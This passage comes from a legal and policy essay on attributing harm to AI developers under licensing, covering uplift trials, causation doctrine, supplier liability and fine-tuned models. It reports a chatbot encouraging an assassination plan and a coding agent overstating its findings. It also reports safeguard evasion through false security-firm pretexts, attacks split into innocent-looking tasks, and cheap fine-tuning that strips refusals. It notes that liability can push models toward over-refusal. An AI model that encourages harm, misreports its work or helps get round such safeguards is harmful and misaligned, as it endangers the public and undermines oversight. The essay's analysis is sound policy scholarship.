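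Together, the two sets of figures prove that the drug killed both of the users who died. According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug, which is 28 of these 2,000. The patients who avoided the drug already account for all 28 deaths, so none of the users would have died without it. The drug looks protective in the second set because terminally ill patients had been avoiding it.

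Something similar could happen with AI. If skilled attackers avoid commercial models because the developer keeps logs, the models' users will mostly be attackers who need the help, and a trial with average volunteers will understate the model's role. If skilled attackers are the most eager users, the trial will overstate it. To tell which is true, a regulator would need to know how often attackers succeed and fail, both with and without models. Few attackers report their failures, so the regulator will seldom have good figures.

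The regulator may also be unsure whether the attacker used the model. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) corrects for this kind of uncertainty by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure occurred, given that the harm occurred. If the probability of causation is 60 percent and there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker used the model, the corrected probability is 30 percent.

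### What uplift trials have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor, and the researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help.

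The trial's main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them, a relative risk of 0.79. Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no uplift on its main measure, but it could not rule out that the models had more than doubled the success rate.

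Other measures suggested that the models helped more. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, an effect that counting successes at the end of a trial can miss. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

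After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task like these by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the formula, 1.42 corresponds to a probability of causation of 30 percent. The top of the interval corresponds to 62 percent, and the bottom gives no lower bound above zero. A regulator could not use these results to decide whether a novice who had succeeded with a model would probably have failed without it.

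Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect on tasks that people do at a computer. Fifty-seven biology novices worked on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts working without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

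This was only partly a randomized trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with programming experience to solve the coding problems with or without AI. The other ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Only they answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the results on six of the eight sets come from ten people. Some participants also found the exact questions from two public sets online.

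The two trials took place within about a year of each other and used models from the same companies, so the models are probably not the main reason their results differed. Answering a question about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying out the procedure. In the laboratory, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If 4.16 is a ratio of success rates, the formula implies that about 76 percent of the correct answers needed AI, but a license decision would concern harm rather than correct answers. A regulator should therefore look for a trial whose outcome resembles the harm under investigation.

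Two cybersecurity studies from February 2026 provide weaker evidence about uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live 24-hour hacking contest in which people worked with an AI assistant while AI agents attempted the same challenges alone. That comparison measures the human contribution, but a regulator would want to know how much the AI helped. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent system to try to match results from a national contest. One student's results can show that something is possible but can't be used to estimate a relative risk. Cyberattacks ought to be easier to study than biology, since volunteers could work on copies of real systems and the whole task takes place on a computer.

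### From a trial average to one offender

A regulator that has a relative risk from a good trial still has to decide whether it applies to the person who did the harm, who may differ from the trial's participants, most obviously in skill. A relative risk of 1.5 can average very different effects. Green and colleagues quote an example in which 10 percent of people have a fivefold risk and everyone else has a 1.1-fold risk. If those people were attackers, the average would imply a probability of causation of one third for all of them, when it would actually be 80 percent for someone in the small group and 9 percent for anyone else.

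In the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues found that the models' effect did not vary significantly with people's reasoning ability or their experience with biology or AI. But the trial was too small to detect moderate differences, and because nearly all the participants were novices, it provides no evidence about how much a model would help a trained virologist.

Measuring participants' skill in future trials would help. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that the range of possible answers narrows when researchers account for people's characteristics. Separate results for beginners, students and professionals would therefore be much more useful to a regulator than a single average.

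Trial results also lag behind new models. The results of both biology trials appeared in February 2026, but participants used models from mid-2025 or earlier. An attacker in December 2026 would have far more capable models. The trials' estimates are probably too low for these newer models, although a developer could reply that its safeguards have also improved.

Those safeguards complicate the comparison further. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so they measured what the models could do rather than the help a customer would have got. Their results are close to what an attacker could get if he found a way around the safeguards, but they overstate the help he received if the model refused half of his questions. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and about 90 percent of their participants reported little difficulty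 in getting the information they needed, so the safeguards on those models may not have made much difference.

Sometimes the best solution is a new trial built around the incident. In the worm case, a regulator could recruit people with about the same programming experience as the criminal, give them a harmless program with the same kind of error, and let half of them use model A. Suppose that 10 of 100 people repair it without A and 40 of 100 with A. Suppose also that one in 20 repaired worms destroys a hospital's records, whoever repaired it. The chance of the harm is then 0.5 percent without A and 2 percent with A. For both the repair and the harm, the relative risk is 4 and the probability of causation is 75 percent. If the model affected only one step of the crime, the regulator can therefore test that step alone.

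This would work much better for a coding error than for a biological attack, where the steps are slow and no responsible regulator would have volunteers repeat them. It would also miss people whom a model persuaded to try.

### Who sets the threshold

Developers already judge how much uplift is too much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as defining "High" risk as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". That definition contains no number, and "existing" risk could include or exclude the risk from competitors' models. Zhang and colleagues report that uplift trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety classification in 2025. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

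Vague wording and small trials are not good enough for a license review, though they may be for a company deciding how carefully to release its own product, because the company can err on the side of caution. If the developer chose the threshold, it would be deciding which of its own failures could put its license at risk.

Researchers can't set the threshold either. They can estimate that a model raises success by a factor of 1.42, but whether that is "material" depends on how bad the harm is and what the public would lose without the model. A 10 percent rise in the chance of an attack that kills thousands may justify stronger action than a doubling of minor fraud would. The courts' threshold of 2 comes from the standard of proof in civil lawsuits, so it has no special authority in licensing, where a legislature could require more or less certainty.

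The legislature should choose the baseline, because that choice determines whether a developer can defend itself by pointing to competitors' models. It could let the regulator set the numerical thresholds in published rules for each type of harm before an incident occurs, with a lower threshold for opening a review than for revoking a license. The rules would also have to specify whether the threshold applies to the best estimate or to one end of the interval around it. For example, the pooled result from Hong and colleagues has a best estimate of 1.42, which is below a threshold of 2, but the upper end of its interval is 2.62, which is above it. Unless the rules settle this in advance, the developer will argue for using the best estimate and the regulator will argue for using the upper end.

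## Does a malicious user's choice end the developer's responsibility?

Suppose a regulator has good evidence that model A tripled a criminal's chance of spreading a computer worm. The developer can still reply that the criminal chose to release the worm and that the developer attacked nobody. Lawyers call the criminal's choice an intervening act, meaning another person's conduct that comes between the defendant's act and the harm. If it ends the defendant's responsibility, they call it a superseding cause.

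American tort law mostly accepts in principle that a defendant can be liable for negligence even when someone else's crime was the immediate cause of the harm, but courts often come close to ruling this out when the defendant is a company that sold something useful. Many people feel that a crime should end the responsibility of others. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, first-year law students usually start out doubting that anyone should be liable for negligence in such cases.

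### Crimes that the defendant should have guarded against

Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another person's deliberate crime is a superseding cause, which relieves a negligent defendant of liability even if his carelessness created the opportunity, unless he should have realized that such a crime was likely. Under section 449, the crime does not excuse the defendant if its likelihood is what made his conduct careless. Suppose a building manager leaves the tenants' keys on a hook in an unlocked lobby, and a thief takes one and burgles a flat. Leaving the keys there is careless only because of thieves, so the duty to look after them would be worthless if the theft excused the manager.

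California courts have taken this rule from *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), as shown in a later decision excerpted by the legal research service Alexi. In that case a tavern owner kept serving a drunk customer, who then drove off and hit another car. The California Supreme Court let the injured driver sue the owner. In 1978 the legislature reversed that outcome by declaring that drinking the alcohol, rather than serving it, was the proximate cause of such injuries. A legislature writing an AI licensing law could likewise shield developers from responsibility for users' misuse, or it could explicitly hold them responsible.

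The Restatement (Third) drops the word "superseding". When someone else's act also caused the harm, section 34 limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, another person's misconduct. H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a chapter of an online law casebook, concludes that the two Restatements reach much the same results.

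To apply these rules, a regulator has to identify the developer's lapse before it considers the user's choice. If the lapse was releasing a model that repairs self-spreading code for anyone who asks, the risk was that someone would spread a worm, so the criminal's decision to spread one does not excuse the developer. If the only lapse was a weak filter for questions about pathogens, the hospital's loss of its records is outside the risk that lapse created, and the lapse should not count against the developer in a review of the worm.

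### Why courts often excuse suppliers

Goldberg and Zipursky argue in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009) that the Restatement (Third) misdescribes the law. Together, its sections would treat carelessly enabling a crime as ordinary negligence. A fertilizer company that knew terrorists could turn its product into a bomb, and did too little about it, could then owe damages to every victim of a bombing. A federal appeals court dismissed such a suit in 1999. Courts have also dismissed claims that phone makers should pay for crashes caused by distracted drivers, and the highest courts of New York and Illinois rejected shooting victims' claims against gun manufacturers.

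Courts do accept a narrower claim, called negligent entrustment. Someone who controls a dangerous thing, almost always a car or a gun, must not let a person they know to be unfit use it. Courts in most states that have considered the question hold that an outright sale does not count as entrustment, because the seller gives up control. Goldberg and Zipursky treat continuing control over the thing as the basis of the duty.

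This reasoning is awkward for a developer that runs its model on its own servers. It lets customers use the model one request at a time instead of selling it to them, and it can cut any of them off, so it resembles a person lending a car more than a car dealer. A lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University includes a claim of negligent entrustment against OpenAI, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. Knowledge is hard to prove in such claims because a developer knows very little about most of its users until they type something alarming.

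Goldberg and Zipursky confine their argument to private lawsuits and take no position on whether government should regulate those who make crimes easier. A regulator can accept their argument and still hold a developer to a stricter rule.

### *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*

Developers are likely to rely on two unanimous decisions of the US Supreme Court. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of someone killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets such an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the group had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of its content. The Court held that failing to stop the group did not amount to helping it. The companies had treated the group much like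 their more than a billion other users, their recommendation algorithms matched content with viewers whatever the content was, and the family had shown no close link between the platforms and this attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies over weapons that traffickers had supplied to drug cartels. A 2005 federal law blocks most suits against gun companies over crimes by third parties, but makes an exception if the company knowingly broke a law on gun sales and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court accepted that some dealers made such sales and that the manufacturers knew it, but found no plausible allegation that the manufacturers had taken part. It therefore did not decide whether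 the manufacturers were a proximate cause of the harm.

Both cases concern aiding and abetting, which requires a defendant to participate consciously in someone else's wrongdoing. Hardly any developer wants its users' crimes to succeed, so developers would almost always win under that test. In a negligence suit or a license review, the question is whether the developer took enough care, and neither decision settles it. The facts also differ, because Islamic State made the videos that the platforms carried, whereas a model generates the help itself in response to a particular request.

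*Taamneh* also left open the possibility that suppliers of unusually dangerous goods could be liable. The Court pointed to a 1943 case in which a drug company had sold a doctor morphine by mail, in amounts far above normal medical use, and had been convicted of conspiring with the doctor. The company could see from the orders alone that something was wrong, and a developer that keeps logs may be in a similar position.

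### Between all misuse and none

Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for all misuse as too broad, for the reasons already given about programming lessons and email. Ramakrishnan also rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, which some people in the industry seem to hold, citing the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng and calling the view "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

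The objection to strict liability also applies to everyday questions, such as which doses of a common medicine are safe and which are unsafe. If a developer must pay damages whenever someone uses its model's answer for self-harm, the model will refuse too many parents and patients. Weil replies that government should subsidize the benefits of AI and leave the liability in place. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how freely the developer lets its model discuss doses, because the developer would receive the money either way and would still save on damages by refusing.

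A compromise would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can separate these from other capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code would, or one that finds flaws in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, which negligence law already takes into account.

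Ramakrishnan deliberately leaves the limits of negligence open, but describes one case that courts should not rule out in advance. A user shows strong signs of distress and then kills himself with information from a model, and the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected those signs. Courts might still set a high bar for such claims. The Restatement (Third) suggests that judges screen suits before any jury hears them when a shop sold a car or gun to someone who later misused it.

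This middle position suits licensing better than it suits damages. Under a negligence rule, a developer that misjudges the limits pays for the whole injury. A regulator can instead order the developer to install the missing monitoring, which costs much less and gives the developer less reason to make the model refuse ordinary questions.

### Three kinds of user

The developer has the weakest excuse when a malicious user states his intent openly. If a criminal pastes in his worm and writes that he wants to attack hospitals, the system has all the information it needs to refuse, and safeguards exist to stop people with such intent.

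Real conversations are seldom so clear. Florida authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the Florida State gunman information about weapons and about when and where an attack would claim the most victims, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*. The accused man has pleaded not guilty. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that, according to the lawsuit, he asked about the busiest times at the student union. Someone selling food there might ask the same thing. But the authorities also say the chatbot told him that an attack can get more media attention if it involves children, information a food seller would not need. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss the case that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says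 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A regulator could test the first claim by reading the whole conversation in order and marking the point, if there is one, at which an innocent explanation stopped being plausible.

A chatbot may also influence the user's choice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he intended to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." He took a crossbow to the grounds of Windsor Castle, where police arrested him. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. The argument that a user's choice broke the chain of causation becomes weaker as that choice becomes less independent.

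The second user knows that the model will refuse and gets around its safeguards, for example by inventing a respectable reason for the request. This gives the developer a better excuse, but not a complete one. Safeguards exist to stop such users, so a developer cannot excuse a weak one by saying that a user got around it. But no safeguard stops everyone, and a developer that built a strong one has not been careless. The regulator should therefore look at how much skill and persistence the user needed. A safeguard that fails after one false sentence is very weak, while one that fails only on the three-hundredth attempt is fairly strong, though the developer should have noticed the earlier attempts.

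Krook proposes criminal offenses for users who knowingly bypass safeguards, and strict liability offenses for developers that cause public harm or create systemic risks. Whatever the merits of the second proposal, it is sensible to judge the developer's responsibility separately from the user's, because punishing the user harshly does not improve the safeguard.

The third user splits his project into requests that each look innocent. Criminal law has long treated a poisoner who sends a poisoned cake by an unsuspecting courier as the killer, and the courier as an innocent agent. A model that sees only harmless fragments is in much the same position as the courier. But its developer is more like the courier company, which decides how carefully to check parcels and whether to compare them with each other.

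In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took reasonable care. When a user splits a harmful task into separate requests, the relevant safeguards are those that connect the requests. If he sent forty fragments from one account in an afternoon, a developer that examined each one alone is responsible for failing to connect them. If he used ten accounts under false names, connecting them is much harder. If he spread the fragments among three companies, none of them could have seen the whole plan, and his choice almost completely excuses each company. Only the regulator could put the pieces together, which is a reason to require companies to share warnings.

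### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented case combines the second and third kinds of user. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

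According to Anthropic, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It examined networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the move from examining a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

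The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defenses. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The operators still had to check the model's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

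Outside experts disputed how much of this was new. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces others could use to look for the same attackers (heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Other skeptics said AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools (*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

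The doubt about what agents can do has become harder to defend, because OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal nine months later with nobody directing it. The complaint about evidence holds up better, because nobody outside Anthropic could check the 80 to 90 percent figure from what it published. If the skeptics were right that older tools would have done nearly as well, the model provided little uplift in this campaign, however much of the work it did.

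If Anthropic had held a license and its account is accurate, the operators' decisions would not be a superseding cause, because intrusion by hostile hackers is one of the main risks that the safeguards existed to prevent. Those decisions also differ from a typical intervening act, such as a theft committed after the manager has left the keys out. The model kept working after each decision on a service that Anthropic controlled, so the company had an opportunity to stop the attack at every step.

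It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have stopped the attack sooner. Genuine security firms ask for the same kind of work, so refusing all of it would have hurt defenders. But anyone can claim to work for a security firm, and at its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several every second, over operations that lasted for days. Anthropic wrote that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but not how long that took. A regulator would want to know that more than the percentage. In its favor, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and authorities, improved its detection, and published a report that it could have kept private. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Developers would soon report very few attacks if a regulator treated every such report as grounds for revoking a license.

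### Drug distributors and gun dealers

Licensing systems already deal with companies whose customers do harm. In the United States, a distributor of controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can revoke the registration if the distributor's acts make that registration inconsistent with the public interest. One of the main considerations is whether the company maintains effective controls against diversion, the movement of drugs out of legitimate medical channels.

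In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's 2015 decision to revoke an Ohio drug distributor's registration. The rules require distributors to report suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The distributor must then refuse to ship the drugs unless it investigates and dispels the suspicion. Masters had a computer system that held questionable orders, but the DEA found that employees had repeatedly cleared or altered opioid orders without an adequate investigation and had not reported them. The DEA based the revocation on the company's handling of orders. It did not have to trace any pill to a death, or show that the causal chain remained intact despite a pharmacist's or addict's choice.

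Gun dealers' licenses work similarly, though the government has to prove a more culpable state of mind. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can revoke a license if the dealer willfully violated federal gun law, for instance by skipping background checks or falsifying sales records. One willful violation can be enough, even if no shooting resulted. Courts have generally read "willfully" to cover a dealer who knew of a legal duty and disregarded it or was plainly indifferent to it.

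In 2002 two men killed ten people around Washington, D.C., with a rifle that had gone missing from a gun shop in Tacoma, Washington. An inspection found that the shop could not account for more than 200 guns, and the ATF revoked the shop's license in 2003 over its records. The killings drew attention to the shop, but the government could revoke the license without proving that better records would have saved anyone.

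| License | What the government must prove | Must a customer have caused a death? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug distributor | Acts inconsistent with the public interest, such as failing to report suspicious orders | No |
| Gun dealer | A willful violation of federal gun law | No |

### How far the comparison goes

The Masters case closely resembles an allegation against OpenAI. Families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have sued the company. One complaint alleges that its automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence, according to Michigan Public (2026). A safety team allegedly urged managers to notify the authorities, but the managers only deactivated the account, and the company allegedly failed to act when the shooter opened another. The families face an obstacle in court because the legal system generally disfavors making a company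 responsible for other people's independent actions, according to the law professor Colin Doyle (LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*). A licensing rule modeled on the DEA's would avoid that obstacle, because regulators would act against the company for its own failure to report a flagged threat. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, has criticized leaving such reports to the companies' discretion, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

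The comparison is weaker for recognizing suspicious customers. Pills are countable, and a small-town pharmacy that orders ten times its usual amount stands out. Prescriptions also mark the legitimate channel for drugs, so diversion has a fairly definite meaning. AI models have no equivalent of a prescription, and a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words. Gun dealers have an even easier task than drug distributors, because the law specifies which form to fill in and which check to run. Until a regulator writes comparable rules on which requests developers must flag, investigate and report, it will be hard to show that a developer willfully broke one.

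Revoking a frontier developer's license would also have much wider effects than revoking a gun dealer's. The country has tens of thousands of licensed gun dealers, so when one closes, honest customers can go to another. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and hospitals, schools and software companies may depend on each of them. The threat of revocation would be less credible as a result, and a regulator would need lesser sanctions that it was willing to use.

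Unlike a distributor, a developer can retrain its model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering others. Masters could only ship pills or hold them back, and had no control over them once they shipped. A regulator can therefore reasonably expect more from a developer, and can order it to retrain the model without closing the business.

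## Who answers when a deployer or fine-tuner has changed the model?

A regulator can order a developer to retrain its model, but the model that caused the harm may differ from the one the developer trained. Other companies give models instructions and tools, switch off safeguards, and train them further on their own data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that these companies can improve a model's capabilities or compromise its safety features, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective.

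To attribute harm from a changed model, the regulator should ask which capability or disposition produced the harm, and who put it there. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in code, and a disposition is something it tends to do, such as refusing to attack a hospital. One company may train a skill into a model and another may make the model willing to use it. If the regulator knows which model the changed one came from, it can compare the two. Attribution is harder when nobody can trace the copy.

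### What each kind of change adds

The smallest change a deployer makes to a model is writing a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Suppose a lender's system prompt tells the model to talk customers out of complaining, and those customers lose money as a result. The lender introduced that behavior, and almost any model that follows instructions would have done the same.

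Responsibility is harder to assign when the deployer gives the model tools. If a hospital lets a model delete patient records and it deletes the wrong ones, the hospital gave it that ability, but its tendency to delete files without checking probably came from the developer's training. The regulator could test this by running the same model in other companies' software. If it deletes carelessly there too, the developer has a problem to fix, even if the hospital was foolish to give it that access.

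*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides responsibility among the people who set a model's objective, train it, deploy it and use it, according to how specific their intentions were and what they could foresee. In one example, a user tells a chatbot about a school shooting, and the chatbot then searches for a map of a particular school and for local gun stores. If the deployer had cut the model's memory between messages, so it could not link them, responsibility would shift from the developer toward the deployer.

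Hilbert reaches a similar result when someone strips the safeguards from a model the developer provides through its own service. The developer's share falls, and the deployer's or user's rises. This may be too generous to the developer. Suppose a developer recommends a separate filter for questions about nerve agents, and a deployer turns it off to save money. The developer supplied a model that could answer those questions and would do so without the filter, and the deployer only removed the filter. If the developer knew there was no other safeguard, it should have made the filter compulsory.

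A customer can also fine-tune a model through the developer's service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer adjusts the model's weights and runs the result on its own computers. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used this method to undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The customer chooses the examples, but the developer can inspect them, test the new model and decline to run it. Ramakrishnan therefore counts inadequate monitoring of fine-tuning among the ways a developer's employees can fail to prevent misuse.

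If the developer instead licenses the weights to a company, that company trains the model on its own computers. The developer sees neither the data nor the result unless the contract requires the company to share them. But the developer chose the customer and wrote the contract, which could have required new safety tests after any fine-tuning. A regulator should read the contract early.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so its maker technically built everything in it, but many of its skills come from the teacher. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over, because a student trained only on helpful answers has few refusals to imitate. A developer that sold the teacher's outputs for this purpose helped create the student. If someone instead collected the outputs through thousands of false accounts,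 the developer is closer to the victim of a theft, and its only possible lapse is failing to notice.

### Component parts

Product liability law has an older rule for products made by several companies, called the component-part doctrine. The maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. For example, a company that sells sound steel is not liable when another company uses it in a badly designed ladder.

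*O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) shows how far a court may take this idea. Crane and another company sold valves and pumps to the US Navy in the 1940s. Patrick O'Neil served on a ship that used them two decades later and eventually died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The asbestos came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. Crane was not liable merely because it could have foreseen the combination.

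The US Supreme Court was stricter with manufacturers in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a similar case under maritime law. It required a manufacturer to warn users if its product needs an added part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

A developer whose customer fine-tuned a model will want to compare itself to Crane, and the comparison works if the model was sound and the customer's data made it dangerous. But the court in *O'Neil* could distinguish the valves from the insulation around them. Fine-tuning mixes the developer's work with the customer's in the same weights, and only experiments can separate the two.

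### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

The order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) sets out Garcia's allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. The company's founders had developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep developing the technology. They left that November to start Character Technologies, and Garcia alleged that the model underlying their app "was invented and initially built" at Google. From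 May 2023 Google also supplied the company with cloud computing. Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing it services did not amount to aiding its alleged wrongdoing.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component part. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the ruling relied on allegations that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, substantially participated in integrating its models, and gave Character.AI access to its cloud infrastructure. Google had objected that the complaint identified no proprietary Google part in the app (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*). Conway also refused to rule out Google's liability for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct (Brittain (2025), *Court Says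 Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

Ramakrishnan notes that in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and four related ones. As a result, no court decided whether Google's contribution was a cause of the death, and the ruling shows only that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

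Some of the allegations about Google would support attribution better than others. Its cloud computing is the weakest evidence, since the same computers would have run a safer app equally well. The model's origin would be stronger evidence if LaMDA already tended to draw people into intense attachments. Google employees had allegedly worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. But according to the complaint, it was Character Technologies that offered characters who insisted they were real people, in an app rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company came in August 2024, after Sewell's death, so it cannot have contributed. A regulator with access to both models could test whether the harmful behavior was already present in Google's, which the judge could not do at that stage.

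### A university that trains a model badly

Component-part doctrine is part of product liability law, which Ramakrishnan stresses covers only commercial sale or distribution. Suppose a university licenses a sound general-purpose model and fine-tunes it to read chest scans, but some of the fine-tuning labels are wrong, so the model learns to classify certain tumors as harmless. The university uses the model only in its own hospital, and a patient dies.

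Product liability probably would not apply to the university for changing the diagnostic model, since nobody sold or distributed it, but negligence law would. The developer's license should not be at stake, because the university's labels led the model to miss those tumors. To check this, the regulator could fine-tune the original model again with correct labels. If the errors disappear, the labels caused them. If they persist, the original model may have had a weakness that the developer should have disclosed.

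Product liability can also be too broad, because it covers everyone in the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who releases an online app built on a company's defective model, and finds it far less plausible to hold the hobbyist liable than the company.

### Compute thresholds in California and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have assigned a developer's duties based on computing power. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become a developer. Below that threshold, the fine-tuned copy was apparently meant to be a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

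Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as added tools or missing safeguards. A model distilled from the original is not a copy, so it would not have counted as a derivative.

The definition of a derivative has a gap. A fine-tuned copy qualifies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for $100,000, unless it also counts as a copy combined with other software. The drafters surely did not intend that, since cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

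According to Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft of the bill stopped counting a model as a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The later fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a smaller share of the original compute as models grow. It is 30 percent for a model trained with 10^26 operations and 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

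The EU also uses a ratio. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification causes "a significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 for others.

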